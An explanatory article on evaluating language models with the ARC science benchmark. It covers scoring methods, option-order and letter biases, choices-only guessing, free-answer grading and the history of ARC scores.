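The first three models score close to chance even on the Easy Set when all the options are presented together, but they get 73% to 81% of the same questions right when each option is scored separately. They must therefore have learned a good deal of school science, but they can't match an answer to its letter.

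OLMo-7B-0424 is a later version of AI2's OLMo-7B. Its joint score on the Challenge Set is 40 points higher than the earlier version's, but its separate score is only 5 points higher. A developer who looked only at the joint scores would greatly overestimate how much more science the new version knows.

Separate scoring is also useful during training. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 throughout its training on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. With joint presentation, the model scored at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then improved quickly. With separate scoring, its results improved from early on but later levelled off. They didn't publish a training curve for ARC, though the results in the table suggest it would look similar.

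OLMES runs both methods and reports the better score, so a weak model gets credit for what it knows and a strong one isn't penalized on questions that require seeing the other options. But two scores in the same column may then come from different methods. OLMES reports 54.2% for Llama 2 7B (separate) and 67.3% for Llama 2 13B (joint), a difference of 13 points. With separate scoring for both, the difference would be only 2 points. Some of the larger model's lead therefore reflects its skill with lettered options rather than its knowledge.

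Small changes to the prompt affect the score far less. When Gu and colleagues altered the punctuation, replaced three of the five solved examples, or did both, Llama 3 8B's score on the Easy Set stayed between 92.3% and 93.1%. This supports Borchmann's assumption that a difference of 20 points or more indicates a change of method, although Gu and colleagues expect less natural prompts to have larger effects.

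*Correct but Unselectable* (Ma, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related gap between producing a correct answer and choosing it. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, write 16 attempts at each of 256 Challenge questions and kept up to eight per question. A second copy of the model, trained to judge answers, then chose among the attempts. A correct answer was available for 218 questions (85.2%), but the judge selected one for only 179 (69.9%). When the researchers repaired incomplete attempts and added new ones, the number of questions with a correct answer available rose to 233, but the judge got only 181 right.

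This is weak evidence that the model knew the answers it failed to choose. Eight random guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸), so a correct attempt in the pool may be a lucky guess. The experiment also didn't use separate scoring, since the judge chose among written answers. Gu and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for separate scoring because they compare the two methods directly on the same models.

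### What current software and reports use

Both methods are still in use. The LM Evaluation Harness' *Prompt Formats* says that in version 0.5 of EleutherAI's software, a user can add "@mcqa" to the name of a test to show the options together or "@cloze" to score them separately. In two other formats, the model writes a response and the software extracts the answer. The documentation recommends "mcqa" for tests such as ARC. But the *Migration Guide* for the same version says existing tests will run as before, and Borchmann used the software's standard ARC test for separate scoring. Someone who runs "arc_challenge" without choosing a format therefore probably still gets separate scoring.

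The names of the scores can also confuse readers. *arc_challenge.yaml*, a settings file that CloverLM's developers published for this software, lists three scores for the same run: "acc" for the raw sum, "acc_norm" for length normalisation and "acc_mutual_info" for PMI. NVIDIA's *LM Evaluation Harness* page includes both "arc_challenge" and "arc_challenge_chat", a version that puts the question in a chat format and gives no solved examples by default. EvalScope, another evaluation program, has the model answer with a letter.

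Recent reports on base models often use separate scoring. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for ARC because base models usually need solved examples before they will answer with a letter. It chooses the option for which the question and option together have the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. This in effect normalises the score by the length of both. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) uses separate scoring for the Easy Set and reports accuracy with both the raw sum and length normalisation. AI2's report on its OLMo 2 models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), follows OLMES and gives the better result from scoring the options separately or showing them together. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025) runs a Finnish version of the Challenge Set with both methods.

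Before comparing two ARC scores, a reader should check that both come from the same question set and the same method, including the same normalisation rule if the method is separate scoring. The number of solved examples in the prompt also matters, as does whether each model is a base model or one trained further to follow instructions. It is safest to compare scores when the same people ran both models with the same settings. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024), a paper on EleutherAI's software, names sensitivity to the evaluation set-up and a lack of transparency among the field's main problems, so these details are often missing.

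When a report doesn't give the method, the score may indicate which one was used. None of the 12 models in Borchmann's replication or the 15 in Gu and colleagues' comparison scored above 71% on the Challenge Set with separate scoring. A score of 85% or 90% therefore almost certainly comes from a test in which the model saw all the options. A score of 55% is harder to interpret, because it could come from Llama 2 70B with separate scoring or from the much weaker Llama 2 7B with joint presentation.

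## Do the order and labels of the options matter?

When the options are presented together, each has a letter and a place in a list, and both can affect the answer. A model may be more likely to answer "C" whatever C stands for, or to choose an option in a particular position, such as the first or last. Neither bias can arise when each option is scored separately, because the model is not given a list.

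*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from the Easy Set. The question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat (A), light (B), solar (C) and electrical (D). Phi-3-mini, a small open model, correctly answered A. Park and Lee then rotated the options, moving each one down a place and the last one to the top, until every option had appeared at every letter. Phi-3-mini answered A each time, so it chose electrical, then solar, then light. Heat still got 32% to 44% of the probability in those three orders, but the option at A got more. A test that used only the original order would have marked the model's answer as correct.

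### Telling letters from positions

We can't tell from the radiator example whether the model favored the letter A or the first position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that answers questions about research papers. The system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, and D was also the last option.

The simplest test is to put every right answer at the same letter and see how the score changes. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) did this with MMLU. Llama 30B scored 68.2% when the right answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. This shows a preference among the options, but the test can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position because both change together.

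Zheng and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a letter. In one, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. A position preference then favours no particular letter, so any remaining preference for a letter must come from the letter itself. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option, so only a position preference could remain.

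For each letter, they calculated the model's recall, which is the share of questions it answers correctly when that letter is the right answer. A model without a preference should have about the same recall for all four letters. They measured the preference as the standard deviation of the four recalls, called "spread" here. Recalls of 90%, 70%, 70% and 50%, for example, have a spread of 14 points. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model.

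| Labels | ARC Challenge, spread | ARC Challenge, accuracy (%) | MMLU, spread | MMLU, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3.3 | 84.3 | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| a, b, c, d | 2.1 | 83.1 | 6.8 | 67.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.1 | 82.3 | 3.8 | 65.8 |
| Letters shuffled | 3.7 | 80.3 | 5.1 | 63.9 |
| No labels | 0.6 | 84.9 | 1.0 | 66.7 |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the spread, and removing them almost eliminated it, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference was mostly for particular letters rather than positions. The MMLU results are stronger evidence because the ARC Challenge test set has only about 290 questions per letter, so chance alone would produce a spread of nearly 2 points.

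Results were less consistent for the other 19 models, from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families. With ordinary letters, the spread on the Challenge Set ranged from 2.3 points for Llama 2 70B to 29.2 for Falcon-7B. Removing the letters reduced the spread by 5.1 points on average, but for Llama 2 13B it rose from 6.0 to 11.5, perhaps because a letter preference and a position preference had partly cancelled out. The researchers also scored these models differently without letters, by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text, so the missing letters may not account for all of the change.

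Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order, such as "œ" and "§". On MMLU, accuracy fell for all 11 models, while the spread rose for ten and stayed the same for Llama 2 70B. New labels therefore seem to bring new preferences. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that models have both kinds of preference, but they couldn't measure how much each contributes.

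Models also differ in which position they are biased towards. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro most often chose the last. No single arrangement of the right answers would be fair to all of them.

### Averaging over the four rotations

One remedy is to ask each question with its options in all four rotations and average each option's probability across them. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities from a model that favours the letter C, for a question about which property of air a barometer measures. The letter in brackets is the option's label in that order.

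| Option | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.08 (A) | 0.07 (B) | 0.18 (C) | 0.09 (D) | 0.105 |
| Pressure | 0.38 (B) | **0.66** (C) | **0.46** (D) | **0.46** (A) | **0.49** |
| Humidity | **0.46** (C) | 0.20 (D) | 0.27 (A) | 0.27 (B) | 0.30 |
| Temperature | 0.08 (D) | 0.07 (A) | 0.09 (B) | 0.18 (C) | 0.105 |

In the first order, the model picks humidity, which is at C. In the other three, it picks pressure, the right answer, which also has the highest average. Averaging helps because every option is at C exactly once, so all four get the same advantage.

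The method needs four prompts per question instead of one. Ok and colleagues used 1,165 Challenge test questions with exactly four options, which would take 4,660 prompts. Using all 24 possible orders would take 27,960. The method also needs the probabilities of the letters, and *GYROval* (2026) notes that commercial services rarely reveal them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers. *PageRecall* uses a less demanding alternative, a majority vote over several orders.

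Zheng and colleagues also propose PriDe, a correction that takes less computation. The model answers only a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in all four orders. For each letter, PriDe averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the letter received in those orders. Each option appears once at each letter, so differences between these averages reflect the model's preference among the letters and not the options. For the barometer question, converting the averages back to probabilities that add up to one gives about 0.40 for C and 0.20 for each of the other letters.

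PriDe averages these estimates over the sample, then prompts the model once for each remaining question and divides each letter's probability by its estimate. Using the barometer estimates on the first order in the table would give pressure 0.38/0.20 = 1.9 and humidity 0.46/0.40 = 1.15, so the model's answer would change to pressure. The whole procedure takes an average of 1.15 prompts per question (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1). PriDe removes the combined effect of letters and positions, so it doesn't have to separate them.

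The table shows the effect of both corrections on the Challenge Set for six of the 20 models, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Spread before correction | Accuracy, one order (%) | Accuracy, four orders averaged (%) | Accuracy, PriDe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.2 | 24.9 | 36.0 | 27.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.4 | 36.0 | 55.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 13.7 | 64.4 | 69.6 | 66.1 |
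| Llama 30B | 4.6 | 67.6 | 73.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 80.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.3 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 84.2 |

Across all 20 models, averaging reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe reduced the spread by 5.6 points but raised accuracy by 1.3. Most of the accuracy gain from averaging therefore probably comes from combining four answers to the same question, which would help even a model without a preference. An averaged score isn't comparable with another model's score from a single order.

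### How far rankings moved

Alzahrani and colleagues tested MMLU, not ARC, and report that small format changes moved models by up to eight places in a ranking of 11. With every right answer at B, Llama 2 7B Chat rose from tenth place to second. Their full results include a larger move, with Llama 2 7B going from last place to first when every right answer was at A.

These results show how strong a preference can be, but they don't measure how unreliable an ordinary ranking is, because no leaderboard puts all its right answers at one letter. In a milder test, the researchers changed the order in which the options were listed but kept each option's letter the same. No model moved more than two places in the ranking on the full MMLU. When they shuffled the options on only three subjects, Yi-6B fell from third to ninth, but those subjects have about 300 questions in total, and the margin of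 error is more than 5 points.

On ARC's Challenge Set, switching from scoring each answer option separately to presenting all the options together was enough, with nothing else changed, to reverse the order of four of the 55 pairs of models. Yi-6B moved the most, from seventh place to fourth.

### What has changed in newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of moving every right answer to one letter, again on MMLU. The table shows the difference in score between each model's best and worst letter, in percentage points, with and without solved examples.

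| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Written reasoning, no examples | Written reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
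| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

In the earlier experiments, the same difference was 43 points for Llama 2 7B and 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, both answering directly without examples, so the effect has shrunk considerably. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to model size, but the direct answers don't support that well, because Qwen3-235B varied more than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 more than its predecessor.

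Written reasoning made a clearer difference, especially for the Qwen3 models. It had done little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose spread on the Challenge Set was 3.4 with written reasoning and 3.3 without. Newer models may reach an answer while reasoning, so the letters would influence them less. Li and colleagues call models that reason at length before answering nearly immune to such preferences, but they tested only two, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in their reasoning modes, and DeepSeek-V4 had little preference to begin with.

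The effect is often larger outside English. With written reasoning and no examples, GPT-5.2's scores in Chinese varied by 20.8 points depending on the letter of the correct answer, and Qwen3-32B's scores in Arabic varied by 29.5. DeepSeek-V4's scores varied by less than 4 points in all five languages tested. Comparing languages using only one option order may therefore mix a model's letter preference with its knowledge.

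Small open models still often change their answers when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues rotated the options for 41 open models on 12 tests, including both ARC sets. On tests with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the right answer was at the best letter than when it was at the worst. Less accurate models changed their answers much more often, typically on questions where their top two options were close in probability.

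The researchers also tested three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions. These models can answer the same prompt differently, so the researchers also repeated questions without reordering the options. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6% when it changed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed (21.0%, compared with 16.8%).

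Models may still slightly favor the first option when no answer is clearly right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests how models tend to act in nuclear crises, with the options in random order. A Claude model chose the first of five options in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

The high scores of current models on ARC limit how much the position of the right answer can matter. If a model averages 97% over the four rotations, its error rates for the four letters add up to 12% (4 × 3%), so its scores for those letters can differ by at most 12 points. The gap would be that large only if every error occurred with the right answer at the same letter.

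### Requiring the right answer in every order

A stricter score counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly in all four orders. The model gets no credit for the invented barometer question under this rule, although it was right in three orders and its averaged probabilities give the right answer. Averaging would even give Phi-3-mini credit for the radiator question, which it got right in only one order. Averaging therefore rewards a model for knowledge that it can't use reliably.

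The strict score can be much lower than average accuracy. If a model's average accuracy over the four orders is x, its strict score must lie between 1 − 4(1 − x) and x. At an average of 95%, the strict score can range from 80%, if every error falls on a different question, to 95%, if the model gets the same questions wrong in every order. A model that always answers "A" averages 25% but has a strict score of zero. Random guessing gives a strict score of 0.4%.

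Variation unrelated to the order also lowers the strict score. If a model has an independent 2% chance of error each time it answers, it will get all four orders right on about 92% of questions (0.98⁴). For models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, an evaluator should therefore repeat the same order four times as well and compare the results.

A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency alone isn't a good goal. Ok and colleagues tested a correction that involves asking each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities. Answers changed less often, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) points out that reordering also can't remove clues in the wording of the options, because the wording moves with the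 option.

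## Can a model pick the right option without reading the question?

The wording of the options can give the answer away, whatever order they are in. The choices-only test measures how often this happens by showing a model the options without the question. For example, the options in one ARC question are a glass bottle, a metal can, a plastic bottle and an apple core. Anyone who has taken a few science exams might guess that the question is about decay and choose the apple core. The question asks what will decay fastest if you throw it away.

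A model that depends on the question should score about 25% without seeing it. Researchers took higher scores as a sign of flawed data because they had seen this problem in datasets written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Crowdworkers often reuse the same words, and if "not" appears mostly in wrong options, a model can learn to avoid options containing it and do well without reading the question.

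In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), Clark, Etzioni and colleagues at AI2 tested this by training a language model, AristoRoBERTa, on ARC's answer options without the questions. It scored 35.9% on the Challenge Set and 36.2% on the Easy Set, roughly half of what it scored with the questions. They concluded that the options alone reveal little about which answer is correct, probably because experts wrote them for real exams.

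### What the first prompted models did

AristoRoBERTa could guess from the options only after training on them. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) were the first to show that language models can do this from a prompt with a few solved examples. They tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on 1,165 Challenge questions, as well as on MMLU and HellaSwag. They compared each score with a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter that is most often right. The models clearly beat this baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The largest margin was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. Unlike ARC, HellaSwag combines right answers written by people with wrong ones written by a model, so a difference in style may give the answer away.

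The researchers then tested three explanations, starting with memory. If the models had seen the test questions in training, they might remember the right letters. The researchers showed them each question with the right answer at all four letters, with four blanks, or with no options at all. A model could do well on these prompts only if it remembered the letter, and the scores hardly rose above the baseline. However, a model might remember the wording of the right answer rather than its letter, and these prompts would not reveal that.

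Another possibility is that some options look right or wrong by themselves. To test this, Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and had them label it true or false. They converted these labels into a score comparable with an ordinary four-option test:

- 1/4 if the model labels every option false, since it would have to guess
- 0 if it labels at least one option true but not the right one
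- 1/k if it labels k options true and the right one is among them

A model that accepts two options, including the right one, gets half a point. On ARC, the models did worse when they saw each option separately than when they saw all four together, so they gain something from comparing the options. The researchers left out Falcon, which could hardly do the task even with the question.

Models may also infer the question from the options. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC, this gave about the same accuracy as the choices-only test. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the test set lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using the questions they had written.

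The researchers read 100 of the questions Llama 2 invented for ARC, half from cases where it chose the right option and half from cases where it chose a wrong one. In the first half, 43 of the 50 questions had an answer among the options, and 42% of those 43 tested the same knowledge as the original. None of the questions in the second half tested the same knowledge. In one of these, the options were aluminium, copper, plastic and water. The original question was which is least likely to let electricity flow, and the answer is plastic. Llama 2 instead invented a question about which is the best conductor and answered it correctly with copper.

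In another sample of 100 invented questions, 28 matched the original, 57 were different but answerable, and 15 had no answer among the options. One of the researchers answered them, splitting the credit when several options fitted. The score was 100% on the matching questions and 29% on the different ones, hardly better than chance, so inventing a question helped mainly when it matched the original. The overall score was about 45% (0.28 + 0.57 × 0.293), and 28 of those 45 points came from the matching questions.

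### How later models explain their guesses

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the test on 12 later models, without showing them solved examples. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC questions right from the options alone, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The table shows ARC results for six of the other models. The last column is for a version of the test with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

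| Model | Direct answer (%) | Written reasoning (%) | Written reasoning, with "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 45.3 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 45.0 |

Written reasoning made only a modest difference when models saw just the answer choices. Across the three benchmarks, it clearly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 cases, compared with at least 25 of 36 when the models also saw the question. Making GPT-5 mini reason for longer added little.

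The wording of the prompt also affects the score. The researchers told the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 48.4% to 41.3%, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

To find out how the models were choosing, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. The traces came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B on ARC, and led to both right and wrong answers. One researcher sorted them by strategy. A second independently labelled 20 of them and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

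| Strategy | What the model does | Example from a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Looks for an option that is true | "Need energy to survive" is a universal truth |
| Elimination | Rejects options that are false | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Finding patterns | Looks for what some options share | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | Works out what the examiner probably asked | The question must be about getting reliable results |
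| Shallow cues | Picks an option for a reason unrelated to science | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Relying on shallow cues was the only strategy clearly linked to wrong answers. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Some of this difference is inevitable, because a model that has guessed the right question can usually answer it. The 83% also isn't directly comparable with Llama 2's 42%, because Llama 2 had to invent a question for every set of options, while the later models could do so only when the options suggested one.

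### Can we trust the traces?

A model may write down reasons that did not influence its choice. The researchers ran three checks for this. In one, the models usually chose the same option with and without written reasoning, so the reasoning wasn't producing completely different answers. In another, GPT-5 read the written reasoning and correctly identified the model's chosen option more than 90% of the time. This check is fairly easy to pass, because written reasoning normally argues for one option.

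In a third, more demanding check, the researchers altered the options of 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly. They duplicated the right answer, added a synonym of it, made it false or replaced an option with nonsense, such as the word "banana" alongside three reasons for studying living things. Every time, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration in the trace. The traces therefore didn't hide these cues, but they could still leave out subtler ones. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence" of how the models choose.

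They also used a trace to repair a question. The question was which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the right answer, because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct. Gemini then wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

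This is only one example, but the repair follows an old rule for exam writers that all the options should be the same kind of thing. The repair doesn't change the science, so a model that reads the question and knows what "exothermic" means should do as well as before.

### A flaw in the test or partial knowledge?

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, see models' success at answering from the options alone as a weakness of the multiple-choice format. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the options without the questions. It reached 39% on MMLU and 87% on HellaSwag. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, it reached 41%, where chance is 10%. In one MMLU-Pro question about entropy, the right answer, 0, is the only option without a unit. They argue that multiple choice tests whether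 a model can separate right options from wrong ones, which is usually easier than producing an answer.

Balepur and his co-authors think that it isn't always a flaw when a model picks the right answer from the choices alone. A pupil who half remembers a topic also rules out false options and considers what the examiner is likely to be asking. A model that eliminates an option because spiders don't eat grass has to know some of the biology that ARC is meant to test.

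The two sides rely on different experiments. Training a model on the answer options alone can reveal any regularity in a dataset, including ones that a model wouldn't use in an ordinary test. Prompting a model without this training shows what it can already do with the options. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro after training, but 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it.

On ARC, the evidence points more towards knowledge. In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues also trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on options alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above the prompted Llama 2, but only close to the baseline on ARC. The researchers conclude that the prompted models succeed on ARC because of what they learned in their general training, not because of patterns in the dataset. T5 had only about 1,000 ARC questions to learn from, so it may have missed some patterns. AristoRoBERTa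 reached 36% after training on options, about 20 points below what GPT-5 scored without such training.

But not all of this knowledge is science. One model, shown only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, chose trees. Its reasoning was that trees are renewable and aluminium is the only metal, and that an examiner was more likely to ask about renewable resources. Sorting the materials took some science, but the final choice depended on familiarity with exams. A pupil would also get credit for this guess, so a multiple-choice score can overstate what a pupil or a model could answer without seeing the options.

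### What 55.7% doesn't tell us

It would be wrong to conclude that GPT-5 ignores the question in 55.7% of its ordinary ARC answers. Some of its choices-only answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that the options give away the answer to a share k of the questions and that the model guesses at random on the rest. Then

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.557

which gives a k of about 0.41. This is a simplification, since a model can also narrow the options to two and guess between them.

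Even for those questions, a model that could find the answer from the options alone may not do so when it has the question. For example, a model that sees the question about decay can choose the apple core based on the fact that food scraps rot quickly. The choices-only test shows that the model can also reach the answer without the question, but not which method it uses when it has the question. Chandak and colleagues also accept that models don't necessarily use such shortcuts when they can see the question.

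If a model scores 95% with the question and 55.7% without it, it must get at least 39% of the questions right only when it sees them. The later Balepur study found wide gaps between these two scores on ARC and MMLU. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly, so their ordinary scores there may depend much more on the options.

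When models could see the question, they still recalled facts and eliminated options in their traces. Shallow cues usually appeared only as a check, after the model had solved the problem. For example, one model calculated a turtle's speed, then wrote that some of the other options were too fast for a turtle.

A more direct test would keep the options and change the question so that a different option is right. The 2024 study recommends building datasets from such question pairs. For example, if the options are aluminium, copper, plastic and water, one question could ask for the best conductor and the other for the worst. A model that ignored the question would give the same answer to both and get at most one right.

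### ARC without the options

Removing the options prevents all of these strategies. AI2 did this in ARC-DA ("direct answer"), a version of ARC in which the model must write its own answer. Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues turned ARC's 7,787 questions into 2,985 questions with 8,436 accepted answers (*Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, 2021).

AI2 first discarded every question whose final sentence contained certain words or phrases, like "which of", "most" or "best". This removed about half of ARC, including questions like "Which of these items contains only a liquid?", which make no sense without options. Five crowdworkers then answered each remaining question, and AI2 kept it only if at least two workers gave answers that shared a meaningful word.

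In-house reviewers removed questions that were still too open, such as "Name an insect." They also corrected the list of accepted answers and reworded incomplete questions. For example, an unfinished sentence about the structure that makes plant cells more rigid than animal cells became a question ending "is called what?" They added shorter versions of long answers, such as "gas" where crowdworkers had written "an invisible gas in the air".

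ARC-DA removes the answer options and combines the Challenge and Easy questions, because a hard question can become easy without its options, and an easy one hard. In ARC, "Water freezing is an example of a" has four options, including "liquid changing to a solid" and "solid changing to a liquid", so the pupil has to get the direction right. ARC-DA also accepts "phase transition" and "a change in state", which describe melting as well.

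Other questions have right answers that aren't among the options. One ARC question asks what many animals depend on plants for, and the options are shelter, pollination, seed dispersal and sunlight. Only shelter is right, but most people would probably say food if they didn't see the options. ARC-DA accepts both answers.

### How to grade a free answer

AI2's preferred method is to have crowdworkers rate how far they agree that an answer is correct, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". It also used two automatic measures. One, F1, counts the words that an answer shares with an accepted answer:

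F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer, and R is the share of the accepted answer's words that the model gave. If the accepted answer is "gravity" and the model writes "force of gravity", P is 1/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.5, although the answer is right. F1 also ignores word order, so "from solid to liquid" scores 1 when the accepted answer is "from liquid to solid". The other measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers, but this wrong answer would still score 0.5.

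The table shows results on the 1,397 test questions for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that AI2 trained further for this task. Some versions were also trained on ARC's multiple-choice questions, and some received sentences from a text search along with each question. The last column shows one researcher's grading of answers to the 338 development questions, with partial credit.

| Further training | Text search | Crowd rating (%) | F1 (%) | ROUGE-L (%) | Researcher's grade (%) |
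|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-DA | No | 72 | 53.5 | 55.7 | 78.8 |
| ARC-DA | Yes | 75 | 59.6 | 61.2 | 84.0 |
| ARC-DA and ARC | No | 75 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 78.7 |
| ARC-DA and ARC | Yes | 81 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 85.9 |

The automatic measures give scores about 15 to 20 points below the crowd ratings, largely because the lists of accepted answers are incomplete. The crowd ratings are probably too low as well. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues estimate that even a perfect set of answers would get only about 90%, because some raters make mistakes.

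Before this further training, UnifiedQA scored 86.8% on the multiple-choice versions of the same test questions without the text search and 92.6% with it. The researchers call the free-answer scores roughly comparable, which is somewhat generous, since the best version still scored about 7 points lower by the researcher's grading and 12 points lower by the crowd's. The options probably helped UnifiedQA only moderately, because some of that gap comes from the grading, and the researcher graded a different set of questions.

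Language models can now grade free answers. In *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024), GPT-4 compared each answer with the correct option from the original test. On 100 answers, its grades agreed well with a human's (kappa 0.83). GPT-4 also selected the questions that could be asked without options, and it kept 3,118 of 3,428 ARC questions, or 91%. AI2 had kept only 38%, using a crude word filter that must have removed some usable questions. But 91% looks too high, given that GPT-4o classed more than a fifth of the questions as hard to answer one option at a time in Borchmann's study. Grading against a single answer is also unfair when a question is loosely worded. A model that wrote "food" for what animals get from plants would probably lose the point, because the answer key lists "shelter".

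Chandak and colleagues select questions more strictly. From MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they kept only those that are specific enough to answer without options and have a single right answer. On a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers software can check, even a model with 1.7 billion parameters graded responses almost perfectly when given the correct answer. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 was much less reliable when it had to grade without it.

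Models also scored lower when they had to write their own answers. On MMLU-Pro and the mathematics problems, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters seemed close to the top of the scale when given options, but without options even models with 32 billion parameters got only about 60% right. The drop may be smaller on ARC, whose questions are much easier. The stricter selection also changes what a test covers. It removed a large share of MMLU-Pro's law, psychology and history questions, and ARC-DA's filter removed many of the questions that ask which of several things is best.

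## Is ARC solved, and what is it still good for?

The strongest language models have solved ARC in English. GPT-4 reached 96.3% on the Challenge Set in 2023, and open models much smaller than today's leading systems now score nearly as high. Researchers still use ARC, mainly to study small models, choose training data and compare languages.

### From chance level to 96%

The table shows selected scores on the Challenge Set since 2018.

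| Year | System | Score (%) | How it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DGEM | 27.1 | Judges whether a retrieved sentence implies the option |
| 2018 | KG² | 31.7 | Compares the option with retrieved text in graph form |
| 2018 | Sun and colleagues' system | 42.3 | Language model trained further on reading comprehension |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 51.5 | Separate scoring, with solved examples |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | about 78.5 | Sees all the options and writes out its answer |
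| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 85.2 | Almost certainly joint presentation |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 96.3 | Almost certainly joint presentation |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | Joint presentation |
| 2026 | Gemma-4-26B | 92.2 | Joint presentation, 500 questions |
| 2026 | Qwen3-30B | 94.9 | Joint presentation |

*Answering Science Exam Questions Using Query Rewriting with Background Knowledge* (2018) reports the scores for KG² and for Sun and colleagues' system. Sun and colleagues started from a language model already trained on general text, an approach that soon outperformed the others.

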